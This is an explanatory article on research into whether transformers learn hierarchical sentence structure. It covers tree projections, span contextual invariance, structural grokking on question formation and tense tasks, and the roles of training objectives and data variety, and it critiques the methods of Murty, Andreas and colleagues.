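# Jacob Andreas and Shikhar Murty on hierarchical structure emerging in transformers

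## How to tell whether a model has learned sentence structure or word order

People produce sentences one word at a time, but a sentence's grammar depends on how its words group into phrases and how those phrases fit inside larger ones. Between November 2022 and October 2023, Shikhar Murty, Pratyusha Sharma, Jacob Andreas and Christopher Manning wrote three papers on whether transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, learn to process sentences as nested phrases or as flat strings of words. Murty is first author of all three. He and Manning were at Stanford University, and Sharma and Andreas were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

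In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022), a paper for the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the four measured how closely a transformer's internal computation resembles a tree of phrases. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (May 2023), for the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), they tested whether small, unmodified transformers apply the right grammatical rule to sentences on which a simpler rule fails. They then added a running record of sentence structure to the transformer in *Pushdown Layers* (October 2023), which appeared at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP).

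### Phrases, trees and attention

In *red apples are delicious*, the words *red apples* form a constituent, a group of words that acts as a unit. A syntax tree shows how a sentence's constituents nest inside one another. According to one leading hypothesis, people work out the meaning of a sentence by following such a tree. They combine *red* with *apples*, then combine the result with *are delicious*. Tree-structured neural networks are designed to work this way. They receive the tree along with the sentence and compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each constituent from the vectors of its two parts, so no word outside *red apples* can affect the vector for that phrase.

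A transformer receives no tree. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which in the small experiments described here are whole words and punctuation marks, and assigns each one a vector. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from other tokens through a mechanism called attention. For token *i*, an attention head computes a weighted average:

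output(*i*) = Σ *α*(*i*,*j*) · *W* *h*(*j*), summed over all tokens *j* up to and including *i*

Here *h*(*j*) is the current vector of token *j*, and *W* is a matrix that the network learns. The weights *α*(*i*,*j*) are positive and add up to one. The network computes them from the vectors for each sentence, so nearly all of a verb's weight can fall on a noun ten words back and almost none on the words between. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and a small feed-forward network processes their combined output before the next layer.

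The model is trained to predict the next word. After each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could follow, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the one that does. Training this way can also teach the model a task, such as turning statements into questions. If the training text consists of a statement, a marker signaling that a question comes next, and then the question, a model that predicts the next word well has learned to do this.

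This machinery doesn't force the computation into the shape of a tree. In *Jack sold red apples*, the vector for *apples* can take in information from *Jack* in the first layer, before the network has combined *red* with *apples*. Attention also keeps no explicit list of which phrases are complete and which are still open. *Pushdown Layers* sets out to add one. A network could still learn attention weights that respect phrase boundaries, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does in practice.

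### Rules that agree in training and part ways in the test

A rule about phrases and a rule about word order often give the same answer on ordinary sentences, so high accuracy on those sentences does not show which rule a model has learned. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) compare this to a learner who sees a blue triangle and hears it called a "blick". The word could mean "triangle" or "blue object", and the choice depends only on the learner's own leanings, which machine learning researchers call inductive biases. To expose these biases, McCoy and colleagues trained networks on data that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers.

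Their main task is to turn an English statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as *does* or *can*, to the front. Every verb in the data has an explicit auxiliary, hence the slightly stilted *does move*, so that the task comes down to choosing which auxiliary to move. The hierarchical rule, which refers to constituents, picks the auxiliary of the main clause. The linear rule picks whichever auxiliary comes first. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, illustrate the difference with two sentences about a walrus:

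| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? |

In the first sentence, the extra clause, *that do wait*, is part of the object and comes after the main auxiliary, so the main auxiliary is also the first one. In the second, *who doesn't sing* is part of the subject, so its auxiliary comes before the main one. During training, the network never has to turn statements of the second kind into questions. Researchers call such training data ambiguous. They hold back 10,000 test questions that only the hierarchical rule gets right, and call these the generalization set. In-domain accuracy is the network's score on a separate test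 of new sentences of the kinds it saw in training. A network that learns from ambiguous data and then gets the generalization set right has generalized hierarchically.

In half of the 100,000 training examples, a marker indicates that the network should copy a statement unchanged instead of turning it into a question. Some of these statements have a clause inside the subject, so the network has been trained on sentences like *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*, and only turning them into questions is new. Without the copying examples, a failure could mean that the sentence type was unfamiliar. The copied sentences also provide some evidence about English sentence structure, although the data leave the rule for forming questions ambiguous. In *my zebras by the yak do read*, for instance, *do* agrees with the distant *zebras* and not with the nearby *yak*.

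The score on the generalization set is the share of questions that begin with the right auxiliary. McCoy and colleagues used this lenient measure because most of their networks garbled the rest of the output, cutting it short or swapping similar words. They left out sentences with two identical auxiliaries, since the first word of the question would be the same under either rule. They also left out sentences with one singular and one plural auxiliary, which a network could get right by matching the number of the subject. Most of their networks produced one of the two candidate auxiliaries more than 98% of the time. A score near zero therefore means that a network applies the linear rule consistently, while a network that applied each rule about half the time would score near 50%. A high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the question may still be wrong.

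The design comes from a debate about how children learn language. In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Noam Chomsky claimed that children seldom hear the sentences that would decide between the two rules, yet all arrive at the hierarchical one, so they must be born with a bias toward hierarchical rules. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz disputed the premise, arguing that children do hear such sentences. An older estimate put them below 0.1% of speech to children, but *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 0.22% for a corpus modelled on what children hear and read.

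McCoy and colleagues added a second task, tense inflection, to avoid mistaking a quirk of question formation for a general bias. The network has to change a past-tense sentence to the present. Most English past-tense verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the verb in *my zebra by the yaks swam* doesn't show which present form is correct, and the network has to find the subject. Under the hierarchical rule, the verb agrees with the subject, *zebra*, and becomes *swims*, while under the linear rule it agrees with the most recent noun, *yaks*, and becomes *swim*. In the ambiguous training pairs, the two nouns match in number, as in *my zebra by the yak swam*, so both rules give the same answer. The copying examples stay in the past tense, so they don't show which rule is correct either. The score is the share of test sentences with the correct main verb.

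For the grokking paper, Murty and colleagues reused both tasks and added a third that uses brackets instead of words. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly nested brackets, such as "([])". Theirs, Dyck(20,10), has 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 levels deep. After "([" the only correct closing bracket is "]", and after "([]" it is ")", so the model has to look past the finished pair to the bracket that is still open. The generalization set contains strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets doesn't occur in the training data. The test measures how often the model ranks the correct closing bracket above the other 19 when the matching opening bracket is at least ten tokens back.

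### What the evidence suggested by 2022

McCoy and colleagues worked mostly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word and carries a running summary forward. They combined three kinds of recurrent unit with three settings for attention and trained each combination 100 times from different seeds, the random starting points of a training run. One combination failed even the in-domain test. Of the other eight, two leaned toward the hierarchical rule on questions, with median scores of 0.78 and 0.64. But on tense inflection, neither got any main verbs right in the median run, and no other recurrent combination scored above 0.04. The two combinations' results on questions therefore didn't reflect a general preference for hierarchy. Those results were also unstable, with one combination's first-word score ranging from 0.17 to 0.90 across seeds.

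Tree-structured networks did far better, scoring 0.99 on questions and 0.94 on tense when given the correct syntax tree for both the input and the output. When McCoy and colleagues kept the tree-shaped computation but supplied trees that always branch to the right, whatever the grammar, the scores fell to 0.05 and 0.07. When they wrote the correct structure into the text as brackets and fed it to an ordinary recurrent network, it scored 0.35 on questions and zero on tense. High scores therefore required both correct trees and a network that computed along them. The ordinary networks were able to learn the hierarchical rule. When their question training data included sentences that distinguish the hierarchical rule from the word-order rule, they put the right auxiliary first every time. But they showed no tendency to learn the hierarchical rule when the data fit both.

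None of these networks was a transformer. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small three-layer transformers on the same two tasks and two more, on negation and reflexive pronouns, with ten seeds each. In-domain accuracy was excellent. On the question generalization set, the transformers' median first-word accuracy was 0.03%, with almost no variation between seeds, while the best recurrent design had a median of 32.9%. The transformers followed the linear rule on tense as well. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers owe their success on grammar benchmarks mainly to huge training sets, and that the architecture contributes no useful bias toward syntax.

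In *Coloring the Blank Slate*, Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022) tested the part of that conclusion about the training set. A transformer they trained only on the task data scored 0.07 on English questions, and almost all its errors were those the linear rule predicts. They then briefly trained four models that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text on the same ambiguous examples. T5 averaged 0.87, its multilingual version mT5 0.99 and BART 0.96. Multilingual BART averaged only 0.59, although it passed 0.90 at some points in training.

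These pretrained models were also much larger than the one trained from scratch, so Mueller and colleagues scrambled their learned weights and trained the same architectures again for up to 500 passes through the data. The highest score any of them reached on English questions was 0.50, and none consistently followed either rule, so size alone did not explain the gap.

Pretraining did lead the models to the hierarchical rule, but it is hard to say exactly what they learned from it. Mueller and colleagues searched 118 million sentences from mT5's training text for statements that stood next to their own question form. They found 13 such pairs, none of which distinguished the hierarchical rule from one based on word order, and estimated that mT5 had seen about two distinguishing pairs in all its English text. The models are therefore very unlikely to have memorized the transformation. But Mueller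 and colleagues acknowledge that the models had probably seen plenty of questions with a clause inside the subject, and a model that has learned what well-formed questions look like depends less on a bias toward hierarchy. The result is good evidence that plain text can teach hierarchical structure, but we can infer little from it about which rule a transformer would favour if it saw only ambiguous examples.

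In 2022, the published results on that narrower point all showed that a transformer trained from scratch learned the linear rule. But those experiments stopped once in-domain accuracy had levelled off, and Murty and colleagues reported in the grokking paper that much longer training changed the result. The tests also score only answers, so even after longer training, a network might front the right auxiliary by relying on some regularity in the artificial data, without building phrases internally. Murty and colleagues had raised this objection to benchmarks in their first paper, and it led them to examine the computation directly.

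## Tree projections: measuring how tree-like a transformer's computation is

To test whether a network builds phrases internally, researchers can compare its vectors with those of a model that certainly does. Andreas (2019) proposed such a comparison, called tree reconstruction error, in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. The researcher starts with inputs whose structure is already known, such as phrases with their syntax trees, and picks a rule for combining two vectors, such as addition. An optimizer then looks for a vector for each basic part, so that combining the parts along the known trees comes as close as possible to the network's vectors. The error is the remaining distance. A low error means that the network's vectors look as if they were built from parts.

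Andreas applied the measure to vectors for two-word English phrases, with addition as the rule. Errors were among the lowest for *application form* and *polo shirt* and among the highest for *lip service* and *nest egg*, whose meanings don't follow from their words. Across all the phrases, the error correlated modestly (−0.34) with human ratings of how much the meaning follows from the words.

The measure depends on having the correct trees. Linguists don't agree on the right tree for every sentence, and a network whose computation followed different trees would look unstructured. Andreas left open how to proceed without known trees. Murty and colleagues took up that problem. Their method considers every possible binary tree over a sentence and picks the one that best describes how the transformer processes the sentence.

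### From masked attention to a tree

A tree-structured network gives *red apples* the same vector in *red apples are delicious* as in *Jack sold red apples*, because words outside the phrase cannot affect it. If a transformer computes in roughly this way, there should be a tree whose constituents keep nearly the same vectors when attention to the rest of the sentence is blocked. The attention weights need not look like a tree, as long as the vectors have this property.

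The method tests every span, meaning every run of adjacent words. The transformer first processes the whole sentence *S* as usual, and adding up the final vectors of the words in span *p* gives the span's vector in context, *v*. The transformer then processes the sentence again with a mask on its attention, which stops the words in the span from taking in information from words outside it. Adding up their vectors now gives the context-free vector, *ṽ*. The span contextual invariance, or SCI, is the cosine distance between the two:

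SCI(*S*, *p*) = 1 − (*v* · *ṽ*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*ṽ*‖)

Despite the name, a low SCI means high invariance, and 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The tree projection is the binary tree whose spans have the lowest total SCI. A ten-word sentence has 4,862 binary trees but only 55 spans, so the method stores the SCI of each span in a chart and builds the tree from those values.

In this invented example, the phrases in *red apples are delicious* have these SCI values: 0.1 for *red apples*, 0.6 for *apples are*, 0.2 for *are delicious*, 0.5 for *red apples are* and 0.4 for *apples are delicious*. The full sentence has no outside context, so its SCI is 0. Single words also count as 0 here, because they belong to every tree and can't affect which tree has the lowest total.

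| Tree | Calculation | Total SCI |
|---|---|---|
| [[red apples] are] delicious | 0.1 + 0.5 | 0.6 |
| [red [apples are]] delicious | 0.6 + 0.5 | 1.1 |
| [red apples] [are delicious] | 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.3 |
| red [[apples are] delicious] | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| red [apples [are delicious]] | 0.2 + 0.4 | 0.6 |

The projection is [red apples] [are delicious], which is also the correct syntax tree. To turn this into a measure of how tree-like the computation is, Murty and colleagues compare the projection with random trees:

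t_score = average over sentences of (mean total SCI of all binary trees − total SCI of the tree projection)

The five trees have a mean of 0.72, so the tree score is 0.72 − 0.3 = 0.42. The subtraction matters because a network that ignored context would have an SCI of 0 for every span, so every tree would fit it perfectly. With the subtraction, its tree score would be 0.

A high tree score doesn't require the tree to be the one a linguist would draw. Where correct trees are available, a separate measure, parse match, compares them with the projections:

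t_parseval = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*P* is the share of the projection's constituents that appear in the correct tree, and *R* is the share of the correct tree's constituents that appear in the projection.

An exact search can find the lowest total in polynomial time, but Murty and colleagues used a faster, greedy procedure in their experiments. It starts with the whole sentence, makes the split whose two parts have the lowest combined SCI, and repeats this inside each part. With the values above, splitting after *apples* gives a combined SCI of 0.3, and the other two splits give 0.4 and 0.5, so the procedure finds the best tree. If *red apples are* had an SCI of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the procedure would split off *delicious* first and end with a total of 0.35, although a tree with a total of 0.3 exists.

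SCI does not correct for span length, so long spans may well get low values for reasons unrelated to syntax. Li and Lu (2023) used a related measure in *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* and found that longer spans tend to score lower simply because less of the sentence remains to be hidden. They therefore rescaled the scores among spans of equal length and used an exact search to find the best tree.

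Murty and colleagues' pseudocode also departs from the formula for the tree score. At each span of the chosen tree, it compares the chosen split with one random split of the same span, rather than scoring whole random trees. For the example sentence, this gives an average score of 0.1 instead of 0.42. Scores from the same procedure can still show whether a model becomes more tree-like in training, but their size doesn't mean what the formula suggests.

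### What a low total guarantees

The choice of SCI rests on a theorem about how well a tree-structured network, *g*, can stand in for the transformer. The error of *g* is the sum, over all sentences and all spans in their trees, of the distance between *g*'s vector and the transformer's vector in context. Finding the best stand-in directly would mean searching over all trees and all network weights together, which is intractable. Theorem 1 gives an upper limit that depends on the trees alone:

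lowest error of any tree-structured network ≤ sum over sentences of the lowest total SCI

The proof starts with any choice of tree for each sentence. Every span in the data has one context-free vector, so a large enough tree-structured network can output exactly that vector for each span. By definition, this network's error is the total SCI of the chosen trees, and the best network's error can't be higher. This holds for any choice of trees, including the ones with the lowest total SCI.

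The two sides are equal under the additional assumption that, for every span, the context-free vector has the smallest total distance of any vector from the span's in-context vectors. A tree-structured network has to give a span such as *red apples* the same vector in every sentence, so under this assumption none can approximate the in-context vectors better than the context-free vectors do. Murty and colleagues checked the assumption on random spans from three datasets. On COGS and GeoQuery, the distance between the context-free vector and the best one eventually fell below 0.05, and they concluded that the assumption roughly holds there. It doesn't hold on M-PCFGSET, so the tree with the lowest total SCI need not be the best approximation for that dataset.

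The proof also assumes that a phrase's context-free vector doesn't depend on the rest of the sentence. In the main experiments, the mask took effect only after a threshold layer, which Murty and colleagues chose to get the best parse match. If words can attend to the whole sentence in the lower layers, the masked vector for *red apples* still carries information from the rest of the sentence and can differ between sentences, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Choosing the threshold this way also used correct trees to tune a method they call unsupervised, which makes the parse match results less impressive than they would be with the threshold fixed at zero.

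A larger problem is that a good fit doesn't establish what linguists usually mean by composition. The proof allows the tree-structured network to be as large as necessary, so it could store a separate vector for every phrase without any general rule for combining words. Andreas had pointed out the same problem with tree reconstruction error. If each input has its own tree and the evaluator can choose any combining function, some function always brings the error to zero.

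Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, deal with this by making simplicity part of the definition. They divide the length of the shortest description of a set of vectors by the length still needed once the sentences are known, which includes the description of the combining function. Vectors that only a lookup table can reproduce count as barely compositional, because the table's size grows exponentially with sentence length. If the function instead assigns a vector to each word and joins them end to end, its size grows only with the vocabulary. SCI has no penalty for complex functions. A low value is evidence that phrase vectors don't depend on their surroundings, but the vectors may not come from one compact rule.

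Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, looked directly for compact rules that predict a phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. They applied Andreas's measure to four pretrained language models, including BERT and GPT-2, using 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-annotated syntax trees. The best rule they tried was usually a weighted sum of the two parts' vectors plus a constant, and it predicted the phrase vectors with some accuracy. But when people judged which phrases were compositional in a set of idioms and matched ordinary phrases, their judgments mostly didn't line up with how well the rule fitted.

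### How the trees changed during training

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the output from them. Attention in the encoder lets each word take in information from later words as well as earlier ones. The encoder had two, four or six layers. The decoder had only two, so that the encoder would do most of the sentence processing.

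Murty and colleagues used three tasks. In COGS, the model translates generated English sentences into logical formulas, so that *A cookie was blessed* becomes an expression with a cookie as the thing blessed. In GeoQuery, it does the same for questions about US geography, but with only 434 training examples, against 24,115 in COGS. M-PCFGSET has 65,734 examples, whose inputs are nested commands on lists, such as reversing one list and interleaving it with another, and the model has to output the final list. They removed the commas from these commands so that the model has to work out the grouping itself. The six-layer model overfitted GeoQuery and they left it out, so there were eight encoders.

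The tree score rose over training in seven of the eight encoders, all except the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. Parse match rose for every encoder on COGS and M-PCFGSET, but not on GeoQuery. Murty and colleagues also trained a probe, a small extra network that learns from correct trees to read syntax out of the encoder's vectors. The probe's accuracy levelled off after about 4,000 training steps on COGS and 50,000 on M-PCFGSET, while the projections kept improving. On M-PCFGSET the projections also matched the correct trees better than the probe did, even though the probe had been trained on such trees.

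This looks less impressive compared with trees that involve no model. A right-branching tree splits off one word at a time from the left, as in [red [apples [are delicious]]], for every sentence. The next table gives the parse match of the projections, in percent, on new examples from each task, using the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best match on the training data.

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
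|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |
| Left-branching | 30.2 | 17.9 | 26.0 |

The projections are well above chance on COGS and M-PCFGSET, so they capture some real structure. But they are only slightly better than the right-branching trees on COGS, and much worse than them on the other two tasks. The rise in parse match may partly reflect a growing tendency to branch to the right, which suits these inputs. The rise in tree score is the stronger finding, because the score measures how well some tree fits the computation, whether or not that tree is correct.

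Murty and colleagues also tested whether the projections describe how information moves between words. For 500 inputs from each task, they picked a word inside a constituent of the projection and added a little random noise to the starting vector of another word, either in the same constituent or outside it at the same distance. In six of the eight encoders, noise inside the constituent changed the first word's final vector more than noise outside it. With constituents from random trees, the two changes were similar. The method chose the constituents for their independence from context, so the test mainly confirms that the projections describe the encoder faithfully. It can't establish that the encoder has found the right phrases.

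Matching the distances was an important control because neighbouring words tend to affect each other anyway and a projection can only group neighbours. A more recent method, *StructLens* (2026), builds trees that can link any two tokens in a layer and measures how often connected groups cover an unbroken run of words. It repeats the measurement on shuffled text to separate the effect of position from that of natural word order.

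### Training without an output to translate into

All eight encoders had learned from pairs of inputs and outputs, and a logical formula already has much of the structure of the sentence it translates. To remove this help, Murty and colleagues trained encoders on the COGS and GeoQuery inputs alone, hiding 15% of the words and having the model guess them, a method also used to train BERT. Parse match did not improve for any of the five models. Murty and colleagues count two of the five as becoming more tree-like, but they also describe a rise in tree-likeness for every GeoQuery model and for the two-layer COGS model, which would make three.

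They attribute the failure to the small amount of data, and the results from pretrained models fit that explanation. Li and Lu extracted trees from BERT and its successor RoBERTa by changing the sentence around each span and measuring how far the vectors moved. One change masks the words outside the span, much as SCI does. The others replace the span with a single mask token or move it to the front or end of the sentence. On English newspaper text, the smaller BERT model reached a parse match of 49.0, against 39.8 for right-branching trees. Without the masking change that resembles SCI, it still reached 44.2, so about half of the improvement depended on that change. Li and Lu used annotated sentences to choose which layer to read, but trained nothing on them. Guessing hidden words can evidently teach a model a fair amount about phrases when it has enough text, though BERT is also larger than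 the models in the COGS and GeoQuery experiments.

### Tree scores and new combinations

If computing along a tree helps a model handle unfamiliar sentences, more tree-like models should do better on them. COGS and GeoQuery both test compositional generalization, where familiar words and structures appear in new combinations. Murty and colleagues trained the four-layer model on each task from five seeds and saved checkpoints throughout. They ranked the checkpoints by accuracy on this test and compared that ranking with rankings by in-domain accuracy, tree score and parse match. On both tasks, the two tree measures correlated with generalization more closely than in-domain accuracy did. M-PCFGSET was not useful for this comparison because in-domain accuracy already predicted generalization perfectly.

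Murty and colleagues suggest choosing the checkpoint with the highest tree score from among those with similar in-domain accuracy. This requires neither syntax trees nor examples of the new combinations. But the correlation gives little reason to think that becoming tree-like caused the better generalization. On COGS, both tree measures and accuracy rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A shared upward trend is a less likely explanation on GeoQuery, where the four-layer encoder was the one whose tree score did not rise in the earlier experiment. Even there, some other change in the model could have affected both tree score and accuracy.

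Andreas's earlier work gives another reason for caution. In 100 pairs of networks that learned to describe objects to each other, pairs with a lower tree reconstruction error tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of 0.50. They also tended to perform worse overall, largely because trivial codes, such as sending the same message every time, count as highly compositional. Some pairs generalized well despite a high error. The tree score avoids the trivial case by comparing against random trees, so a network that produced the same vector for everything would score 0. This comparison doesn't rule out models that generalize well without being tree-like.

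Stronger evidence would come from comparing models that generalize differently after the same amount of training, or from deliberately making a model more tree-like. Murty and colleagues took the first approach in the grokking paper, where the tree score predicted which model depth generalized best. Later work took the second by turning the idea behind SCI into a training loss.

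## Structural grokking: hierarchical rules learned after long training

Researchers had good reason to train for longer. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It answered those almost perfectly in under 1,000 training steps, but needed close to a million to do as well on the other half. They called this "grokking", meaning improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples.

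Murty and colleagues looked for something similar in grammar. They use the term "structural grokking" for hierarchical generalization that appears long after in-domain accuracy has levelled off.

### Training past the plateau

They trained language models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, using ten seeds at each depth. For each of the two English tasks, they trained every model for 300,000 updates on batches of eight examples, or 24 passes through the training data. For the bracket task, they allowed 400,000 updates.

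Training loss on the English tasks was flat from about step 10,000. Early stopping, the common practice of ending training when accuracy on held-out in-domain examples stops improving, would have left mean generalization accuracy under 40% on questions and under 50% on tense. After the full training run, the means were far higher, though still below 90% on questions and 80% on tense.

Extra training didn't help at every depth. Murty and colleagues found that the share of seeds whose generalization accuracy passed 80% followed an inverted U, highest at intermediate depths. They therefore had two explanations for the earlier failures: researchers had stopped training too early, or had used models that were too shallow or too deep. With ten seeds per depth, a single run changes the share by ten percentage points, so the inverted U is more certain than the exact depth of its peak.

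Nobody has explained why models that are too shallow or too deep fail. For grammars with a fixed depth and no recursion, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, constructed transformers that predict the valid next words, with depth proportional to the grammar's. Their proof shows that this depth is enough, but a shallower model might also succeed, and the proof doesn't cover what models learn in training. The failure of deep models is even harder to attribute to limited capacity, since extra layers can simply pass their input along.

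Murty and colleagues also looked for a property of the network that would identify the best depth. They tested the overall size of the weights, which earlier work had linked to grokking. Power and colleagues had found that pulling weights towards zero during training more than halved the number of examples needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Murty and colleagues also tested attention sparsity, or how much the heads concentrate their attention on a few tokens. Neither property identified the best depth, but the tree score did, as the models that generalized best were also the most tree-like.

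The computations of all the models grew closer to the correct syntax trees, even in models that failed to generalize. A network can evidently organize its computation around roughly the right phrases and still front the wrong auxiliary. The evidence linking tree score to generalization comes from only a few model depths and two tasks, and the link may not be causal. Murty and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only English, artificial grammars and small models.

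### The training objective

Murty and colleagues' models differed from the earlier transformers in another way, which neither of their explanations covers. The earlier ones had an encoder and a decoder, and their training loss counted only the output, such as the finished question. A language model's loss also counts every word of the statement that comes before it. Ahuja and colleagues tested whether this mattered by comparing five training objectives:

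- language modelling, which predicts every word of the statement and the question;
- sequence-to-sequence training, the encoder-decoder method of the earlier studies;
- prefix language modelling, which uses a single decoder but leaves the statement out of the loss;
- classification, in which the network only names the auxiliary to move;
- cloze completion, in which it fills in missing auxiliaries or verbs.

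They used question formation in English and German, tense inflection, turning active sentences into passive ones, and a simple agreement task, in which the model chooses the verb form in a single sentence. Almost every combination of task and training objective reached nearly 100% accuracy in-domain, but only the language modelling objective generalized well on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% over five seeds on both English questions and tense, and some seeds reached 100%. It averaged close to 100% on German questions and passives, so the effect isn't limited to English.

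Early stopping and unsuitable depth probably don't fully explain why the other objectives did worse than language modelling. Ahuja and colleagues trained models with those objectives on English questions for the same 300,000 steps, at depths from 2 to 16 layers, and none matched language modelling. The closest was a 12-layer prefix model, which averaged 60%, with perfect scores from three of five seeds. On German questions and passives, some prefix models did as well as the language models, so including the statement in the loss isn't always necessary.

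The objective may matter because a language model also has to learn to predict the statement. To predict *do* in *my zebras by the yak do read*, it has to use the number of the distant subject, whereas a model trained to predict only the output can copy the verb from the statement. Ahuja and colleagues similarly suggest that phrase structure helps a network predict whole sequences, even if moving the first auxiliary is an easier way to form the question. The benefit doesn't seem limited to transformers. A recurrent network they trained on English questions also generalized hierarchically as a language model but failed to do so with sequence-to-sequence training.

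The comparison between objectives is less clean for classification, which can't use the copying examples. When Ahuja and colleagues removed those examples from a language model's training data, its accuracy on the question generalization set dropped sharply. The classifier's failure on questions may therefore be partly due to its training data.

The tense task has a different problem, which is that the subject in its dataset is always the first noun. A network can get every main verb right by making it agree with that noun, without identifying any phrases. The sequence-to-sequence models did about as well as the language models on this task. When Ahuja and colleagues checked for the shortcut with tree projections, the language model's tree score rose during training, while the sequence-to-sequence model's stayed low. A simple probe could also recover the words' syntactic categories from the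 language model with 99% accuracy, against 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model. The same shortcut was available to Murty and colleagues' models, so their results on tense are weaker evidence for a hierarchical rule than their results on questions.

### Two rules in one network

Since in-domain accuracy levels off long before generalization improves, a model might first follow the linear rule and later replace it. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both rules inside one network by switching off some of its attention heads. Each of their six-layer question models had 48 heads. The researchers attached an adjustable gate to each head and trained only the gates, leaving the network's original weights unchanged, with a penalty for every head left on. After training, each gate was fully open or fully closed.

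They applied this method to a checkpoint from step 15,000, which scored 30% on the generalization set. When they trained the gates on 100 examples from that set, the remaining heads scored 100%. When they instead rewarded correct answers on the training data and penalized them on the generalization examples, they found another subset of heads that scored 100% in-domain and 0% on the generalization set, as the linear rule would. The same network could therefore follow either rule, depending on which heads were kept.

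Training gates on generalization examples could create a rule that the network had never learned. To check, Ahuja and colleagues ran the procedure on networks with random weights, and it never did better than guessing among the four auxiliaries. They also trained a model on data with 10,000 added examples that only the hierarchical rule fits. In that model, they found no subset of heads that followed the linear rule with any of the 128 search settings they tried. The two subsets thus seem to come from the ambiguity of the data.

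The linear subset became detectable at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both remained detectable for most of the rest of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. Since the hierarchical heads were there early on, these models seem to generalize late because different heads come to dominate the output. This may not be true of every model, since the search on average found neither subset in models with one head per layer, which still averaged 70% on the generalization set.

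### Simplicity as an explanation

Why would a network favour the hierarchical rule at all, if moving the first auxiliary looks simpler? Ahuja and colleagues argue that the hierarchical rule can be simpler once the network has to account for whole sentences. They made the argument precise with Bayes' rule, which scores a grammar *G* on data *D* by

log *p*(*G* | *D*) = log *p*(*D* | *G*) + log *p*(*G*) + constant

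The first term measures fit, or how probable the data are under the grammar. The second measures simplicity, and it falls as the grammar has more symbols and rules.

They wrote one grammar for each agreement rule in the simple agreement task. The hierarchical grammar builds sentences from nested phrases, and the linear one generates them from left to right. They added two extreme cases for comparison. One is a list of every sentence pattern in the dataset, where a pattern is a sequence of word categories such as determiner, singular noun, intransitive verb. The other is a free-order grammar, which allows any kind of word to follow any other. They scored all four grammars on a varied dataset of 120 patterns and a simple one of 12. Both datasets fit either agreement rule. Scores closer to zero are better.

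| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 patterns | Fit, 120 patterns | Total, 120 patterns | Total, 12 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| Memorized list | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Free order | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

The linear grammar fits the varied data slightly better, but it needs 63 rules, while the hierarchical grammar needs 38. The hierarchical grammar can describe a noun phrase once and reuse it as subject or object, but the linear grammar needs separate rules for each position. The free-order grammar has the best total on the simple data. It contains neither agreement rule, so by this argument a model should favour neither.

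Language models trained on the two datasets behaved accordingly. With 120 patterns, they chose the correct main verb in nearly 100% of test sentences. They also did well when Ahuja and colleagues scored every verb in the sentence, where making verbs agree with the first noun would score only 33%. With 12 patterns, they chose correctly about half the time, and changing the number of layers didn't produce a preference for the hierarchical rule.

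The predicted failure depends on including the free-order grammar in the comparison, because the hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one on the simple data. On varied data, the size of the hierarchical grammar's lead depends on how well the grammars are written. Its lead over the linear grammar shrank from 229 to 67 when Ahuja and colleagues used a search to simplify the grammars. The hierarchical grammar stayed ahead under all 49 combinations of settings they tried for the simplicity term.

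Ahuja and colleagues can show only a correlation with two datasets, and they don't claim that transformers contain these grammars. The argument also doesn't explain the delay, since an ideal learner that weighed fit against simplicity would have no reason to spend thousands of steps on the linear rule first. The datasets also differ in more than their number of patterns, since only the varied one has relative clauses, such as *who doesn't sing*.

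### Center embedding and variety in the training data

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, examined sentence type and sentence variety in separate experiments, with 50 seeds for each main training set. They focused on center embedding, in which a clause separates a subject from its verb, as in *My walrus who doesn't sing does move*. To predict the main auxiliary in such a sentence, a model must track the subject across a clause of varying length. In a right-branching sentence, such as *My walrus does move the dogs that do wait*, it needs only the word just before the auxiliary.

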